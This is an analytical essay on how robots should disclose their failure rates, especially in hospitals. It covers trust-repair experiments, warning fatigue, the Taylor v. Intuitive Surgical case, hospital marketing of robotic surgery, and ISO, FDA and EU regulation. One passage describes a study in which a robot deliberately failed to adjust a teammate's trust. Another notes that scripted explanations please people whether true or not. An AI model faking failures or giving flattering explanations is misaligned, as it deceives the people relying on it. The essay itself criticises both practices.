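Trust averaged 6.66 on a seven-point scale after a faultless first puzzle and 5.69 after the first failure. People trusted the robot more if it acknowledged misplacing a piece or failing to grasp one, but acknowledging that it had frozen made no significant difference. People also rated the robot as less intelligent when its second failure was different from the first than when it was the same, perhaps because a single recurring fault looks easier to contain.

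Acknowledging the mistake had some practical value. When the robot did nothing, people were unsure whether to help, and one participant thought a misplaced piece meant they had misread the puzzle. A patient might similarly blame themselves for moving when the robot had missed the vein. But the vague apology restored trust about as well as the precise one, with no significant difference, even though it gave people much less information and left them to fix the mistake. This suggests the ratings reflected the acknowledgement itself more than what people had learned about the robot.

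Tabatabaei and colleagues conclude that a robot may not need to mention a failure that people hardly notice, such as a short freeze. This protects the robot's ratings, but it is poor advice for a hospital, where the staff need to know about every freeze even if the patient may not. A freeze that is harmless while the robot holds a puzzle piece may be serious while it has a needle in someone's arm, and several freezes in a day may mean that a part is wearing out.

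In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) compared apologies, denials, explanations and promises from a robot co-worker that kept making mistakes. None fully restored people's view of how trustworthy the robot was. Apologies, explanations and promises did about equally well, and denials did worst. The incomplete recovery may well be the correct response, since someone who has watched a robot fail three times has good reason to expect less of it, though the researchers treat it as a limit of these strategies.

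Promises to improve also risk lowering trust. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe an experiment by Nesset and colleagues in which trust fell further when a robot promised to improve and then failed again than when it did not respond to its failure at all. Unless somebody has repaired the gripper or changed the software, the robot has no basis for promising to do better.

Two studies from 2025 show how much a robot's manner can change people's opinions when its performance stays the same. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics and Trust Repair*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had 30 students at Virginia Tech work with a four-legged robot that carried an arm and a small screen. It fetched foam bricks in one task and counted them in the other. The robot succeeded and showed a happy face, then failed, then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a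 second chance. The students rated their trust from 0 to 100 at each stage.

| Task | After success | After failure | After apology | Share of lost trust recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching bricks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 44% |
| Counting bricks | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 38% |

Between the second and third ratings, the robot did nothing but apologise. Ratings of its warmth, such as how friendly it was, recovered most. Ratings of its competence also rose, from the low 50s to the low 60s in the fetching task, although the students had seen no new evidence of competence. The study had no comparison group that saw a failure without an apology, so some of the recovery may be due to the passage of time. Among the five students who had started with the worst opinion of robots, trust fell further after the first apology.

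Yadollahi, Doğan and colleagues (2025), in *Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment*, tested robots' explanations of their mistakes using online videos of two robots: Furhat, a stationary robot with an expressive projected face, and Pepper, a wheeled humanoid whose face does not move. The 415 people in the main study first saw their robot perform either well or badly in a restaurant. Everyone then saw it make several mistakes in a museum. In some videos, the robot apologized for each mistake and explained it in one sentence. For example, Furhat talked over a visitor and explained that the visitor's voice was too low, and Pepper dropped an object and explained that it was too heavy.

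The explanations improved people's view of Furhat, especially among those who had seen it do badly before, but hardly affected their view of Pepper. The two robots gave similar explanations, so the difference may come from their faces, although their failures also differed somewhat. The researchers had staged the failures, so the causes the robots named were scripted. An explanation can evidently please people whether or not it is true, and a manufacturer could exploit this.

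None of these four experiments on trust repair shows that people ended up with a more accurate view of the robot. Suppose a robot places 70% of pieces correctly, and someone expects it to place 90%. After seeing it fail, they lower their estimate to 60%, and an apology raises it to 80%. A trust questionnaire would record a successful repair, but their estimate is still off by 10 points, now too high instead of too low.

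An explanation could be more useful if it told people when the robot fails. If the robot drops wet cups but rarely drops dry ones, it could say "I can't grip wet cups," and a nurse would know to dry the cup first. To test this, researchers would have to ask people to predict the robot's next attempts, some with wet cups and some with dry ones, and compare the predictions with the results. An apology alone would probably not help people make accurate predictions.

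A robot can aim for suitable trust instead of high trust, but the methods can be troubling. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that estimates a teammate's trust while they clear a table together, and chooses its actions to get the best long-term result for the team. It was tested with 201 people in simulation and 20 with a real robot. The robot built up trust by moving low-risk objects first, and sometimes failed on purpose to adjust the person's trust. The person may then rely on the robot to the right degree, but because of a faked failure. A patient who learned that a robot had fumbled deliberately would have reason to doubt everything else it had shown them. The robot could instead have told the person which objects it was likely to drop.

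### Too many warnings and too much silence

Warnings take attention, and people who hear a lot of them may stop listening. *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes* (Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2012) provides some evidence for this from a reanalysis of the 2012 driving experiment. After each wrong turn by the robot, a recorded message gave the operator the number of wrong turns so far and the penalty. Operators changed the robot's level of autonomy 400 times in the runs with changing reliability, and only 39 of those changes were responses to a warning.

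Among the operators who did respond, those who had let more warnings build up reacted more slowly to the latest one. They also trusted the robot less yet left more of the driving to it, the opposite of what a warning should achieve. Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that when a robot keeps failing, people can't tell its errors from their own and settle for the easier way to drive.

The evidence for warning fatigue is weaker than it looks. The warning count reset whenever an operator switched modes, so operators who were reluctant to switch would have accumulated more warnings even if the warnings had no effect on them. The warnings also came after the mistake, and warnings that come in time to prevent one may hold people's attention better.

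A display that is always on has a similar weakness. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, cite an experiment by Okamura and Yamada in which people kept relying too much on a machine even though they could always see a reliability indicator. They did change their behaviour when their over-reliance triggered an additional signal.

Fukuchi and Yamada's own answer is the Predictive Reliance Calibrator, a program that gives a cue only when the cue is likely to help. It first estimates the AI's chance of success at the current task, $p$. It then predicts how likely the person is to give the task to the AI if they see a confidence figure, $r_{\text{cue}}$, and if they don't, $r_{\text{none}}$. The prediction comes from a model that takes in the person's earlier choices and the cues they have already had. Finally, the program compares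 two gaps:

$$\Delta_{\text{cue}} = |r_{\text{cue}} - p| \qquad \Delta_{\text{none}} = |r_{\text{none}} - p|$$

The program shows the person a cue if it would sufficiently narrow the gap between the AI's chance of success and the predicted probability that the person will choose the AI. In one case, the AI had an 85.4% chance of success, and the model predicted a 65.7% chance that the person would choose it with the cue and a 34.9% chance without. The cue would narrow the gap from about 50 percentage points to about 20, so the program showed it, and the person correctly chose the AI. A designer can reduce the number of cues by raising the improvement required to show one.

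The test used distorted text like the kind websites use to keep out bots. For each of 60 images, a person decided whether to read it themselves or leave it to an AI that was right about half the time. The AI read one style of image with 90% accuracy and always misread two others, so people could learn some of its limits by watching. When the program chose the cues for 52 people, the quality of their decisions hardly changed as the cues became fewer. In a comparison group of 151 people who got cues at random, decisions got worse with fewer cues. People were not randomly assigned to the two groups, because the researchers had recruited the comparison group earlier to train the model. Still, the result supports the idea that well-timed cues can replace many badly timed ones.

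The method would be difficult to move to a hospital. In one run, the researchers had set the program to give cues for only about a fifth of the images, and it gave none while a participant passed the AI three images of distorted text in a row, all of which the AI got wrong. Three such failures with a needle could bruise patients' arms, so a program should leave out far fewer warnings when a failure can hurt someone. The model also needs a history of the person's choices, which a nurse on the ward could build up but a new patient could not.

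Another limitation of the program, which Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge, is that it ignores how good the person is at the task. People got 84.4% of the images right on their own. If an AI has a 60% chance of reading an image correctly and the person has a 90% chance, the person should always read it, but the program would try to get them to choose the AI about 60% of the time.

Yanco concludes more simply from the driving experiment that a robot should give feedback only when it is failing. This would demand less of people's attention, but they would then take silence to mean that nothing is wrong. An apology can reassure them in the same way. If Malle and colleagues are right about the skills people read into robots, they may assume that a robot that apologises for dropping a cup would also notice a pinched finger.

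How much a nurse can trust the robot's silence depends on how many problems the robot fails to detect. If the blood-drawing robot flags every blurred image, about 1% of its unflagged draws miss. If it flags only half of the blurred images, then in 200 draws it would give 10 warnings and stay silent 190 times, and 5 of the silent draws (2.6%) would miss. A nurse who has learned to attend to another patient whenever the robot is silent would be away for all five. The hospital can measure the miss rates for draws with and without a warning by recording them separately, and it should give the nurse both rates before she decides when it is safe to leave the bedside.

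## The view that a responsible human should do the telling

Many people would say that a nurse who knows how often the robot misses a vein should be the one to tell the patient. The patient may ask whether a second attempt hurts more than the first, or whether his blood thinners matter, and she can answer or find someone who can. If she sees that he has stopped listening, she can start again. She can also offer to draw the blood herself.

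People can also hold a doctor to account. Donna Johnson could sue her neurosurgeon over what he had told her about his experience, and a doctor who knows this has a reason to get the number right. A robot has nothing to lose by giving a false figure. Its manufacturer does, but the manufacturer is also the seller, and it wrote the robot's script or chose the model that produces its speech. A patient who hears "I'm very reliable" is therefore hearing the seller's claim. Allen, Rodríguez Hannikainen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, note that on many philosophical accounts an AI cannot take a patient's consent, because it cannot bear moral responsibility.

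The argument against letting a robot vouch for itself is strongest when the robot describes its track record or advises a patient on choosing between it and a nurse, and much weaker when it reports that an ultrasound image is blurred. Drivers rely on a fuel gauge every day, although it can't bear moral responsibility either. They use it only to check how much fuel is in the tank, not to learn how often such gauges are wrong or whether another car would have been a better choice. A report of a blurred image is similar to a gauge reading because it describes only a current condition.

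### From the manufacturer to the patient

A nurse can pass on only what she has been told. Suppose the manufacturer's logs show that the robots have missed 11 of 300 veins since Tuesday's update. The hospital's training sheet, printed in January, gives last year's miss rate of 4%. The nurse remembers "four or five per cent", and the patient hears that the robot is very good, although nobody has lied.

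Washington State law relies on such a chain. Under its *learned intermediary* doctrine, the maker of a medical product meets its duty to warn patients by warning the doctor, who then decides what to tell them. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (Owens, 2017), the state's Supreme Court considered whether warning the doctor also met the maker's duty to the hospital that had bought the robot.

Fred Taylor had prostate cancer. In September 2008 Scott Bildsten removed his prostate with a da Vinci robot at Harrison Medical Center. Bildsten had done 80 to 100 such operations by open surgery but only two with the robot, both under supervision. Taylor's was the first he did with the robot unsupervised. Intuitive, the robot's maker, advised surgeons to start with simple cases and to avoid patients with a body mass index of 30 or more or with earlier lower abdominal surgery. Taylor's index was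 39, and he had had three such surgeries. Intuitive also advised tilting the patient steeply head-down, which Bildsten did not do because of Taylor's weight. The operation tore Taylor's rectum. He was left incontinent and unable to walk without help, and he died about four years later.

Taylor's widow pursued the claim against Intuitive. The jury found that the company had not been negligent in warning Bildsten, but the trial judge had declined to tell the jurors that the company also had a duty to warn the hospital. The Supreme Court held that Intuitive did have that duty and ordered a new trial. Justice Owens reasoned that the hospital decides which surgeons may use the robot and can't set sensible requirements without knowing the risks. Harrison let surgeons operate alone after two supervised procedures, while two other hospitals in the state required three and four. Experts testified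 that surgeons become confident with the robot only after 150 to 250 procedures.

Eric Miller, a lawyer in Seattle, called the decision an unwarranted expansion of the duty to warn in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers' Duty to Warn* (Miller, 2017). The state's hospital association had also sided with Intuitive, arguing that a hospital is not best placed to decide which procedure a patient should have. That is true, but the facts favour the court. Bildsten had the warnings, knew that Taylor was a poor candidate and went ahead. Warning a second recipient makes it more likely that someone will act on the warning. A hospital that had the same warnings could have barred surgeons from starting with such patients.

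The ruling is less helpful to patients who want a failure rate. Intuitive's warnings covered which patients to avoid using the robot on and how to position them, and the duty to tell the patient stayed with the doctor. The court also based the hospital's right to be warned on a statute that requires warnings "with the product". It noted that the statute directs later warnings to "product users", and it did not need to decide whether a manufacturer must tell the hospital about a fault that appears after a software update.

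The same trial shows why someone needs to explain a record. An Intuitive representative testified that, apart from Taylor's operation, Harrison's robot programme had been very successful. To rebut this, Taylor's side offered a list of 233 robotic operations at the hospital with notes on complications. The judge excluded it, and the Supreme Court agreed, partly because no expert explained the notes. The jurors could not have known which complications were serious or which operations were comparable with Taylor's. The judge did tell them to disregard the representative's testimony about other incidents. A patient who receives a printout of the robot's log has the same difficulty interpreting it, and there is usually no judge to tell the patient to disregard the manufacturer's claims.

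Some of what the hospital knows also never reaches the patient. Allen and colleagues cite research showing that the junior doctors who often seek consent in Britain and Australia frequently lack training in the procedure or knowledge of it. In a survey of 550 British surgeons, 49% finished consent discussions in ten minutes or less, and patients commonly have these discussions on the morning of surgery.

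Autonomous robots could leave staff with even less time to explain. Suppose a nurse supervises four blood-drawing robots, each of which needs her attention 10% of the time. If their problems are independent, then whenever she talks to one patient, there is a 27% chance that at least one of the other three robots needs her. She may also have to remember four reliability records, if the robots have different software or work on different wards.

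### Humans oversell too

A person with plenty of time and the right figures may still give a flattering account, and hospitals' own websites are evidence of this. *Robotic Surgery Claims on United States Hospital Websites* covers the sites of 400 randomly chosen hospitals as they stood in June 2010. Of the 41% that described robotic surgery, 86% called it clinically superior, but only 2% described the group of patients behind the comparison, and none mentioned a specific risk. Of these same sites, 73% used images or text supplied by the manufacturer.

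Marty Makary, who led the research, objected to industry writing material for official hospital websites, according to HealthDay. Intuitive confirmed that it provided ready-made content but disputed the findings. Live Science's *Despite Claims, No Evidence that Robotic Surgery Is Better Than Traditional* reports that the company offered the content on a DVD. Promotional text from manufacturers evidently reaches patients more easily than warnings do.

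Other researchers found the same pattern in particular specialties. Schiavone, Kuo and colleagues, in *The commercialization of robotic surgery*, examined what larger hospitals published about robotic gynaecological surgery. Of the 432 hospitals they looked at in six states, 44% had published something, according to *Hospital websites don't tell whole story on robot-assisted surgery* (O'Reilly, 2012). Fewer than 15% cited evidence, and fewer than 5% gave costs and complications. Becker's Hospital Review reported that websites about robotic prostate removal did better, though 42% still left out the risks.

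Individual surgeons' websites are no more reliable. Rinehart, Stambough and colleagues (*Robotic Total Knee Arthroplasty Surgeon Marketing*, 2024) collected 50 of them from the five largest American cities and compared their claims about robotic knee replacement with published research.

| Claim | Publications for | Publications against |
|---|---|---|
| More precise | 18 | 5 |
| Less pain | 8 | 5 |
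| Less tissue injury | 4 | 1 |
| Faster recovery | 10 | 18 |
| Better outcomes or function | 9 | 26 |
| Less blood loss | 1 | 5 |
| Longer-lasting implant | 0 | 3 |
| Minimally invasive | 0 | 1 |

The count gives weak and strong studies the same weight, so it can't settle whether a claim is true. It does show that surgeons were promising better outcomes when most of the publications that addressed the point contradicted that claim. Ten sites, each presented as one surgeon's own, made the same five claims in the same words, which suggests that someone else wrote them.

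The quality of such information was still only fair in July 2024, when Venosa, Romanini and colleagues searched for patient websites on robotic hip replacement for *Quality and readability of patient information on robotic-assisted hip arthroplasty*. The 27 sites averaged 45 out of 80 on a standard quality scale. Private hospitals' sites averaged 43, and the two sites from national health systems averaged 51. Many sites lacked a balanced discussion of risks and alternatives, and only 18% disclosed conflicts of interest.

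A surgeon may be much franker in the consulting room than on a website, which is an advertisement, but some surgeons also receive money from the manufacturer. *Receipt of Industry Payments and Surgeons' Adoption of Robotic-Assisted Surgery* (Loh, Norton and colleagues, 2026) followed 20,313 American surgeons from 2011 to 2021. The share of operations done with a robot rose from 0.8% to 11.6% among surgeons who received a payment from Intuitive, and from 0.6% to 1.4% among those who never did. After adjustment, payment was associated with an increase of 9.9 percentage points, and larger payments with larger increases.

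Most payments were for education and training, which a surgeon needs before using the robot, so part of the rise probably reflects surgeons who had already decided to adopt it. The researchers also did not observe what anyone told a patient. The closest evidence on that is *Industry Payments and Sentiments Toward Robotic Surgery Among US Physicians* (Loh, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which analysed social media posts by 268 physicians. It found that the quarter who were paid the most by industry became more positive about robotic surgery after payment, while the rest did not change. Patients can hold a surgeon to account only for conflicts they know about, so a surgeon who recommends a robot should mention any money from its maker.

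### What happens when the messenger changes

Allen and colleagues tested how much the speaker's identity matters when the words stay the same. In November 2024 they gave 376 people in Britain the transcript of a consent conversation about gallbladder surgery. Each was told that the patient had talked to either the surgeon, a junior doctor or an AI app. About 89% were strongly satisfied when the speaker was the surgeon, 82% when it was the junior doctor and 45% when it was the app.

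In the story, Robin could use the app for two weeks before the operation, while each human talked for only ten minutes on the morning of the operation. Participants still preferred a human. But they were judging somebody else's consent, and a person can be satisfied with an explanation and still misunderstand the risk.

Software did better in trials with real patients. Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI*, reviewed 33 studies, including a few randomised trials of AI that helped to obtain consent. Patients with AI assistance understood the risks of their procedure significantly better than those whose physicians led the process. Before vasectomies, clinicians rated patients' understanding at 8.8 on average with AI and 6.7 without, and consultations took about 8 minutes instead of 11. Patients awaiting knee replacements were less anxious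 with AI assistance.

There were few of these trials, and people knew whether they were dealing with an AI, which is hard to avoid. The clinicians' ratings are also a poor substitute for testing the patients. Even so, the results weaken the assumption that because patients prefer a human, a human explains better. Patients may also ask software embarrassing questions that they would not ask a busy surgeon, but these results cover understanding, anxiety and time, so they can't confirm this.

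In all of this work, software explained a procedure that it would not perform itself. A search found no studies in which a robot told patients its own failure rate. The nearest equivalent is one of three pilot studies in *More Than Trust* (Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues, 2024), by researchers mostly at King's College London. In it, 50 people online imagined an unfamiliar robot asking them to follow it out of a burning building, hand over their ID or unplug another robot's cable. They ranked six things the robot might offer to persuade them, including a statistic based on its past performance. Eight people ranked the statistic first for the fire, 12 for the ID request and 7 for the cable request. For repeating the instruction, the numbers were 12, 5 and 14 respectively.

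Patients may still want a robot's statistics. One participant pointed out that figures seem unimportant during an evacuation, but a patient deciding about next week's treatment has time to consider them. Participants were also asked what would persuade people to obey, and a failure rate isn't meant to do that.

Explanations seem to matter more when a machine does the work. *The effect of subjective understanding on patients' trust in AI* describes five studies of hospital services that prepare intravenous drugs. Patients trusted an AI service less than a human one, partly because they believed they understood what a human would do. An informed-consent explanation increased how well patients felt they understood the AI and how much they trusted it, but had no significant effect on how well they felt they understood the human. People may therefore ask too few questions about the nurse, which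 is another reason to give her miss rate alongside the robot's.

Having a human do the telling also puts trust in that human at risk. In a Delft University of Technology master's thesis, *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration* (Guo, 2026), participants built block structures with guidance from either a person or a robot. They trusted the robot less at first, but trust fell more sharply when the person made a mistake. After an apology, an explanation and a promise, only trust in the robot returned to its starting level. If this carries over to a hospital, a nurse who assures a patient that the robot won't miss may lose more of his trust than the robot does when it misses. Telling him how often it misses is safer for her and more honest.

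### The robot's manner

Comparisons between humans and robots are also hard to interpret because the two may differ in manner. A nurse makes eye contact, nods, and pauses when a patient frowns. If patients trust her figures more than a robot's, they may be responding to this behaviour rather than to the fact that she is human.

Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, varied a robot's body language. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. With half of the men, Pepper gestured, nodded and made eye contact, while with the rest it used the same script but stayed motionless. The men chose survival items for a desert island and ranked paintings, and could change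 their answers after hearing Pepper's opinion. Pepper's comments made sense in the first two rounds, but in the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and gave illogical reasons.

Pepper's influence on decisions fell from 0.25 to 0.10 on the researchers' scale, according to Humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire*. Trust fell sharply whether or not Pepper was expressive, so expressiveness did not make up for bad advice. Men who reported less trust in the expressive robot were also less influenced by it, while trust and decisions were only loosely related among men with the motionless one. Brain activity linked to reasoning about other people also rose when the expressive robot made mistakes.

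People lose more trust in an expressive robot when it makes mistakes, which the researchers treat as a trade-off for designers. For a patient this may be an advantage, since somebody with good reason to distrust a robot ought to stop following its advice. The evidence for this greater loss of trust is tentative, however. It comes partly from exploratory analyses, all the participants were men, and Pepper's mistakes were bad manners and bad logic, not clinical errors such as misplacing a needle.

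Appearance can affect trust even when a robot makes no mistakes. In another of the King's College pilots, 46 people watched videos of two robots giving identical instructions. In the fire, 93% would have followed the larger robot, which has a humanlike upper body, and 79% the smaller one, a box on wheels. For unplugging the cable, 66% would have followed the larger robot and 88% the smaller. Some people thought the large robot's broad shoulders gave it the authority of a policeman, and others found the small one cute, but neither impression is evidence of competence. The review *Enhancing trust in healthcare robotics* found only three studies of health workers' trust in robots. It reports that in one of them, a French experiment with 30 participants, a robot's expressive face and subjective introduction raised trust.

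Researchers could separate the effects of who tells patients and how they are told by having a warm nurse, a brisk nurse, an expressive robot and a motionless robot each give patients the same miss rate. Patients would then predict how many of the robot's next 100 draws would miss, and the best messenger would be the one whose patients predicted most accurately.

### A human who stands behind the robot

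A human can also vouch for a robot without being in the room. The third King's College pilot tested this idea with a *guarantor*, a person or organisation responsible for the robot. Fifty people said whether they would obey the robot in each situation, and then whether they would obey it if a specialist such as a fire marshal or security guard had deployed it.

| Request | Would comply | Would comply with a specialist behind the robot |
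|---|---|---|
| Follow the robot out of a fire | 94% | 96% |
| Hand over ID | 26% | 38% |
| Unplug another robot's cable | 32% | 44% |

The two larger gains amount to six people each. The same people answered both questions, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. The guarantor was also identified by job title, and a named nurse whom the patient has met might do better. Even with the assurance, most people refused the ID and cable requests. The assurance made one participant think that "the robot could be lying", since somebody could have programmed it to say that.

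Agreement also does not always indicate trust. Many people said they would follow the robot out of the fire because they had nowhere else to go, and a patient may accept a robot for the same reason if nobody has offered a nurse. When asked what else they wanted to know in the fire, participants mentioned when the robot had failed or been hacked. A guarantor who gives only a job title does not provide that information.

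### Dividing the work

The obvious compromise is for a human, such as a nurse, to give the robot's record, answer questions and discuss alternatives, while the robot uses its sensors to report its present state. There is a little evidence that people accept a robot working under a human. In a University of Toronto experiment with 32 people, participants were more likely to trust the robot Pepper's help when it assisted a human authority than when it was in charge, according to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*.

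What the nurse tells the patient has to fit with the robot's warnings. If she says that the robot misses 4 veins in 100 and a warning light then comes on, the patient may think that she misled him. She can prevent this by giving the separate rates for clear and blurred images beforehand, and by saying that she will take over if the light comes on. The hospital also needs a rule for when only the nurse or only the robot detects a problem. It is safest to let either of them stop the draw, so that the nurse can act on a problem even when the light is off, though this will cause some unnecessary stops.

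This arrangement fails if the nurse only repeats the manufacturer's figure. Her presence makes someone answerable for the conversation, but it adds no evidence about the robot. To get that evidence, the hospital has to count how often its own robot misses and compare that with the manufacturer's rate. It could give her a dated sheet with both figures, the software version and the name of the person who checked them. If nobody at the hospital will sign the sheet, to be honest with the patient she should say that the hospital doesn't know how often its robot misses.

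## The view that safety should be guaranteed, not left to people to judge

Some people think the safety of robots should be guaranteed the way the safety of lifts is. Passengers rely on an inspector to check a lift's brakes and close it if they are worn, so they don't need to read its failure rate before stepping in. For robots, experts would decide how safe a robot has to be, test it, and keep it away from people until it passed.

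On this view, telling patients and bystanders how reliable a robot is leaves safety to the people least able to protect themselves. Suppose a blood-drawing robot misses 20 veins in 100 and the nurses miss 10. If the hospital gives every patient both figures, a confident patient will ask for a nurse. One who is feverish, speaks little of the language or hates making a fuss will probably get the robot. A regulator who barred robots that miss more veins than nurses do would protect both patients. A regulator can also protect people who are given no choice, such as a visitor sitting within reach of the robot's arm.

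The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, shares part of this worry. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether AI functions that patients use carry more risk than those that professionals use, because patients may be less able to tell when an output is unreliable.

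Safety engineers already treat warnings as a last resort. The international standard for robots that help people in daily life, ISO's *Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers safe design, protective measures and information for use, and engineers prefer them in that order. If a gripper could crush a finger, they should first make it too weak to do so. If the gripper has to be strong, they should add a sensor that stops it, and warn people only about the danger that remains.

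But a lift does one job in a closed shaft, and its brakes grip if the cable snaps. Robots have to work in new rooms or on new veins, and an update can change how they move, so a certifier can't guarantee that they are safe. The standard itself aims to reduce risks "to an acceptable level".

### How a robot gets its certificate

The manufacturer begins with a risk assessment. It lists the ways the robot could hurt someone, estimates how likely and severe each harm is, and changes the design until the remaining risk is acceptable.

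Some of the limits are physical. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for industrial robots that work beside people, sets force and pressure limits for each part of the body. A robot may press on a hand with up to 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms, and a brief knock may be twice as hard. A tester can check this by driving the robot's arm into a padded force sensor. The main industrial standard now has its own requirements for robots that share a workspace with people, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The specification's pressure limits come from a study of the pressure at which 100 healthy adults began to feel pain, so they are a poor guide for a patient on blood thinners, who might bruise from a push that doesn't hurt.

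Other limits concern performance. China has published its first six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027. Under these standards, a one-armed grasp should succeed at least 90% of the time with rigid objects and 85% with fragile ones, and robots near people should move no faster than 0.5 metres a second, about half of a strolling pace, according to the Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). One standard describes a simulated test course, so that different companies' robots are tested in the same scenes under the same rules. The standards are voluntary, according to RFID世界网's *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026).

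A certificate also comes with conditions of use. A manufacturer that tested its robot only on adults in a clinic has no evidence that the robot can draw blood from a child in an ambulance. Once the robot is on sale, somebody has to watch for failures that the tests missed and have the power to stop its use.

### Gaps between the rules

Several rules are new or unfinished. The table gives their position, with the ISO entries as they stood in June 2026.

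| Rule | Robots covered | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots that are not medical devices | Current edition |
| Revised ISO 13482 | Service robots in homes and businesses, except medical ones | Final draft |
| ISO 25785-1 | Self-balancing robots in industry | Committee draft |
| China's six standards | Humanoids | Voluntary, from April 2027 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery sold in the EU, including robots | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
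| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | AI in listed sensitive uses and in some regulated products | December 2027 for listed uses, August 2028 for products |

The EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk AI systems to state the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, though lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the Act's original dates. A medical robot's instructions would normally go to the hospital, so a patient would still depend on somebody there to pass the figure on.

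The Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess certain safety functions that rely on machine learning. Genorma's *prEN ISO 13482* lists the revised service-robot standard under both the old and new machinery rules. If the EU formally recognises a standard, manufacturers that follow it can presume they meet the legal requirements it covers.

IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports criticism of the revision from Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea. Lee says it covers hazards, risk assessment and different uses, but sets no limits, test methods or means of enforcement for the complexities of robots and people working together. This is a little harsh on test methods, since ISO published a separate technical report on testing personal care robots in 2020, which HumanoidIntel lists. The missing limits are a bigger problem,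 because two manufacturers could follow the same procedure and settle on different levels of acceptable risk.

Humanoids also fall over. Cutting the power makes most machines safe, but a two-legged robot without power may fall on the person it was helping. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a 2025 talk for the standards body ASTM, Prather called stability the main safety concern with humanoids and found that no current standard fully dealt with it. ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* would help fill this gap in industrial settings, but it would not cover humanoids in homes.

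The gaps may take years to close. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that standards lag behind the technology. China's industry ministry has proposed at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Two of the proposals would help with honest disclosure: a common method for grading what a humanoid can do and a unique identifier for each robot. The identifier would let investigators connect an accident in one city with a fault in another.

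### How the FDA controls medical robots

Medical robots face stricter regulation. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a talk by an FDA official, explains that the agency sorts devices into three classes by risk. All devices must meet general controls. Moderate-risk devices must also meet *special controls*, which are requirements for a particular type of device, such as a certain test, label or training. Makers of high-risk devices usually have to show directly that the devices are safe and effective.

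For most surgical robots, manufacturers have taken an easier route, showing that the robot is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. When a new kind of moderate-risk device has no such predecessor, the FDA writes special controls for it, and manufacturers can then compare later devices to that device.

Adding autonomy can move a device into the high-risk class. Agler warns that a robot may carry out a mistake before anyone can interrupt it, and that staff who do less may lose track of what is happening. But few robots with much autonomy have gone through this classification system. According to MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices*, 86% of FDA-cleared surgical robots were at the lowest level of autonomy that counts as robotic assistance and only 6% were at level 3, where the robot can plan part of a task and carry it out once the surgeon approves.

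In September 2026 the FDA published 50 pages of draft guidance on what makers of surgical robots should submit, including information on control delays, instrument positions, clinical data and training (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). The guidance doesn't cover autonomous robots or robots that a surgeon controls from outside the operating room, though the agency thinks some of the advice may be relevant to them (Medmarc, *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems*).

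The FDA discussed those robots at a public workshop on 2 and 3 December 2026. It invited patients as well as manufacturers and clinicians, to learn from their experience how to weigh benefits and risks, according to FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026). The programme included terminology, technical questions and future policy. By then the agency had authorised more than 50 robotic systems (RAPS, *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*). It was still discussing terminology, which suggests that detailed requirements for autonomous robots are some way off.

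### Accepting more uncertainty at the start

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Most of the published examples are software that gives advice or prescribes, but the paper's scale of independence extends to fully autonomous action. A medical robot that runs on a robot foundation model could therefore plausibly fall under the same approach.

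The FDA is considering whether to assess generative AI medical devices somewhat as medicine assesses doctors. A device would first take standard tests, and false confidence would count as a safety failure, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). It would then go through more realistic trials, which could include running the software during real care with its output hidden from staff. This would only partly test a blood-drawing robot. The robot could mark where it would put the needle while a nurse drew the blood, but nobody would learn whether its needle would have slipped.

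The FDA also asks whether it could accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about benefits and risks if manufacturers monitored their devices more closely after release. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices authorised, has lobbied for this since 2024. It argues that a trial tests one version of the software in one group of patients and can cost enough to bankrupt a company before its first sale, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The first point is a good argument for robots, because their software may change soon after the trial.

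The FDA has not decided to make this trade. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), formal policy could take months or years. Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) notes that the agency has suggested similar trades before but been reluctant to make them. The lawyer Kayla Cristales told MedTech Dive that if the agency does make such trades, it may rely heavily on the companies for updates.

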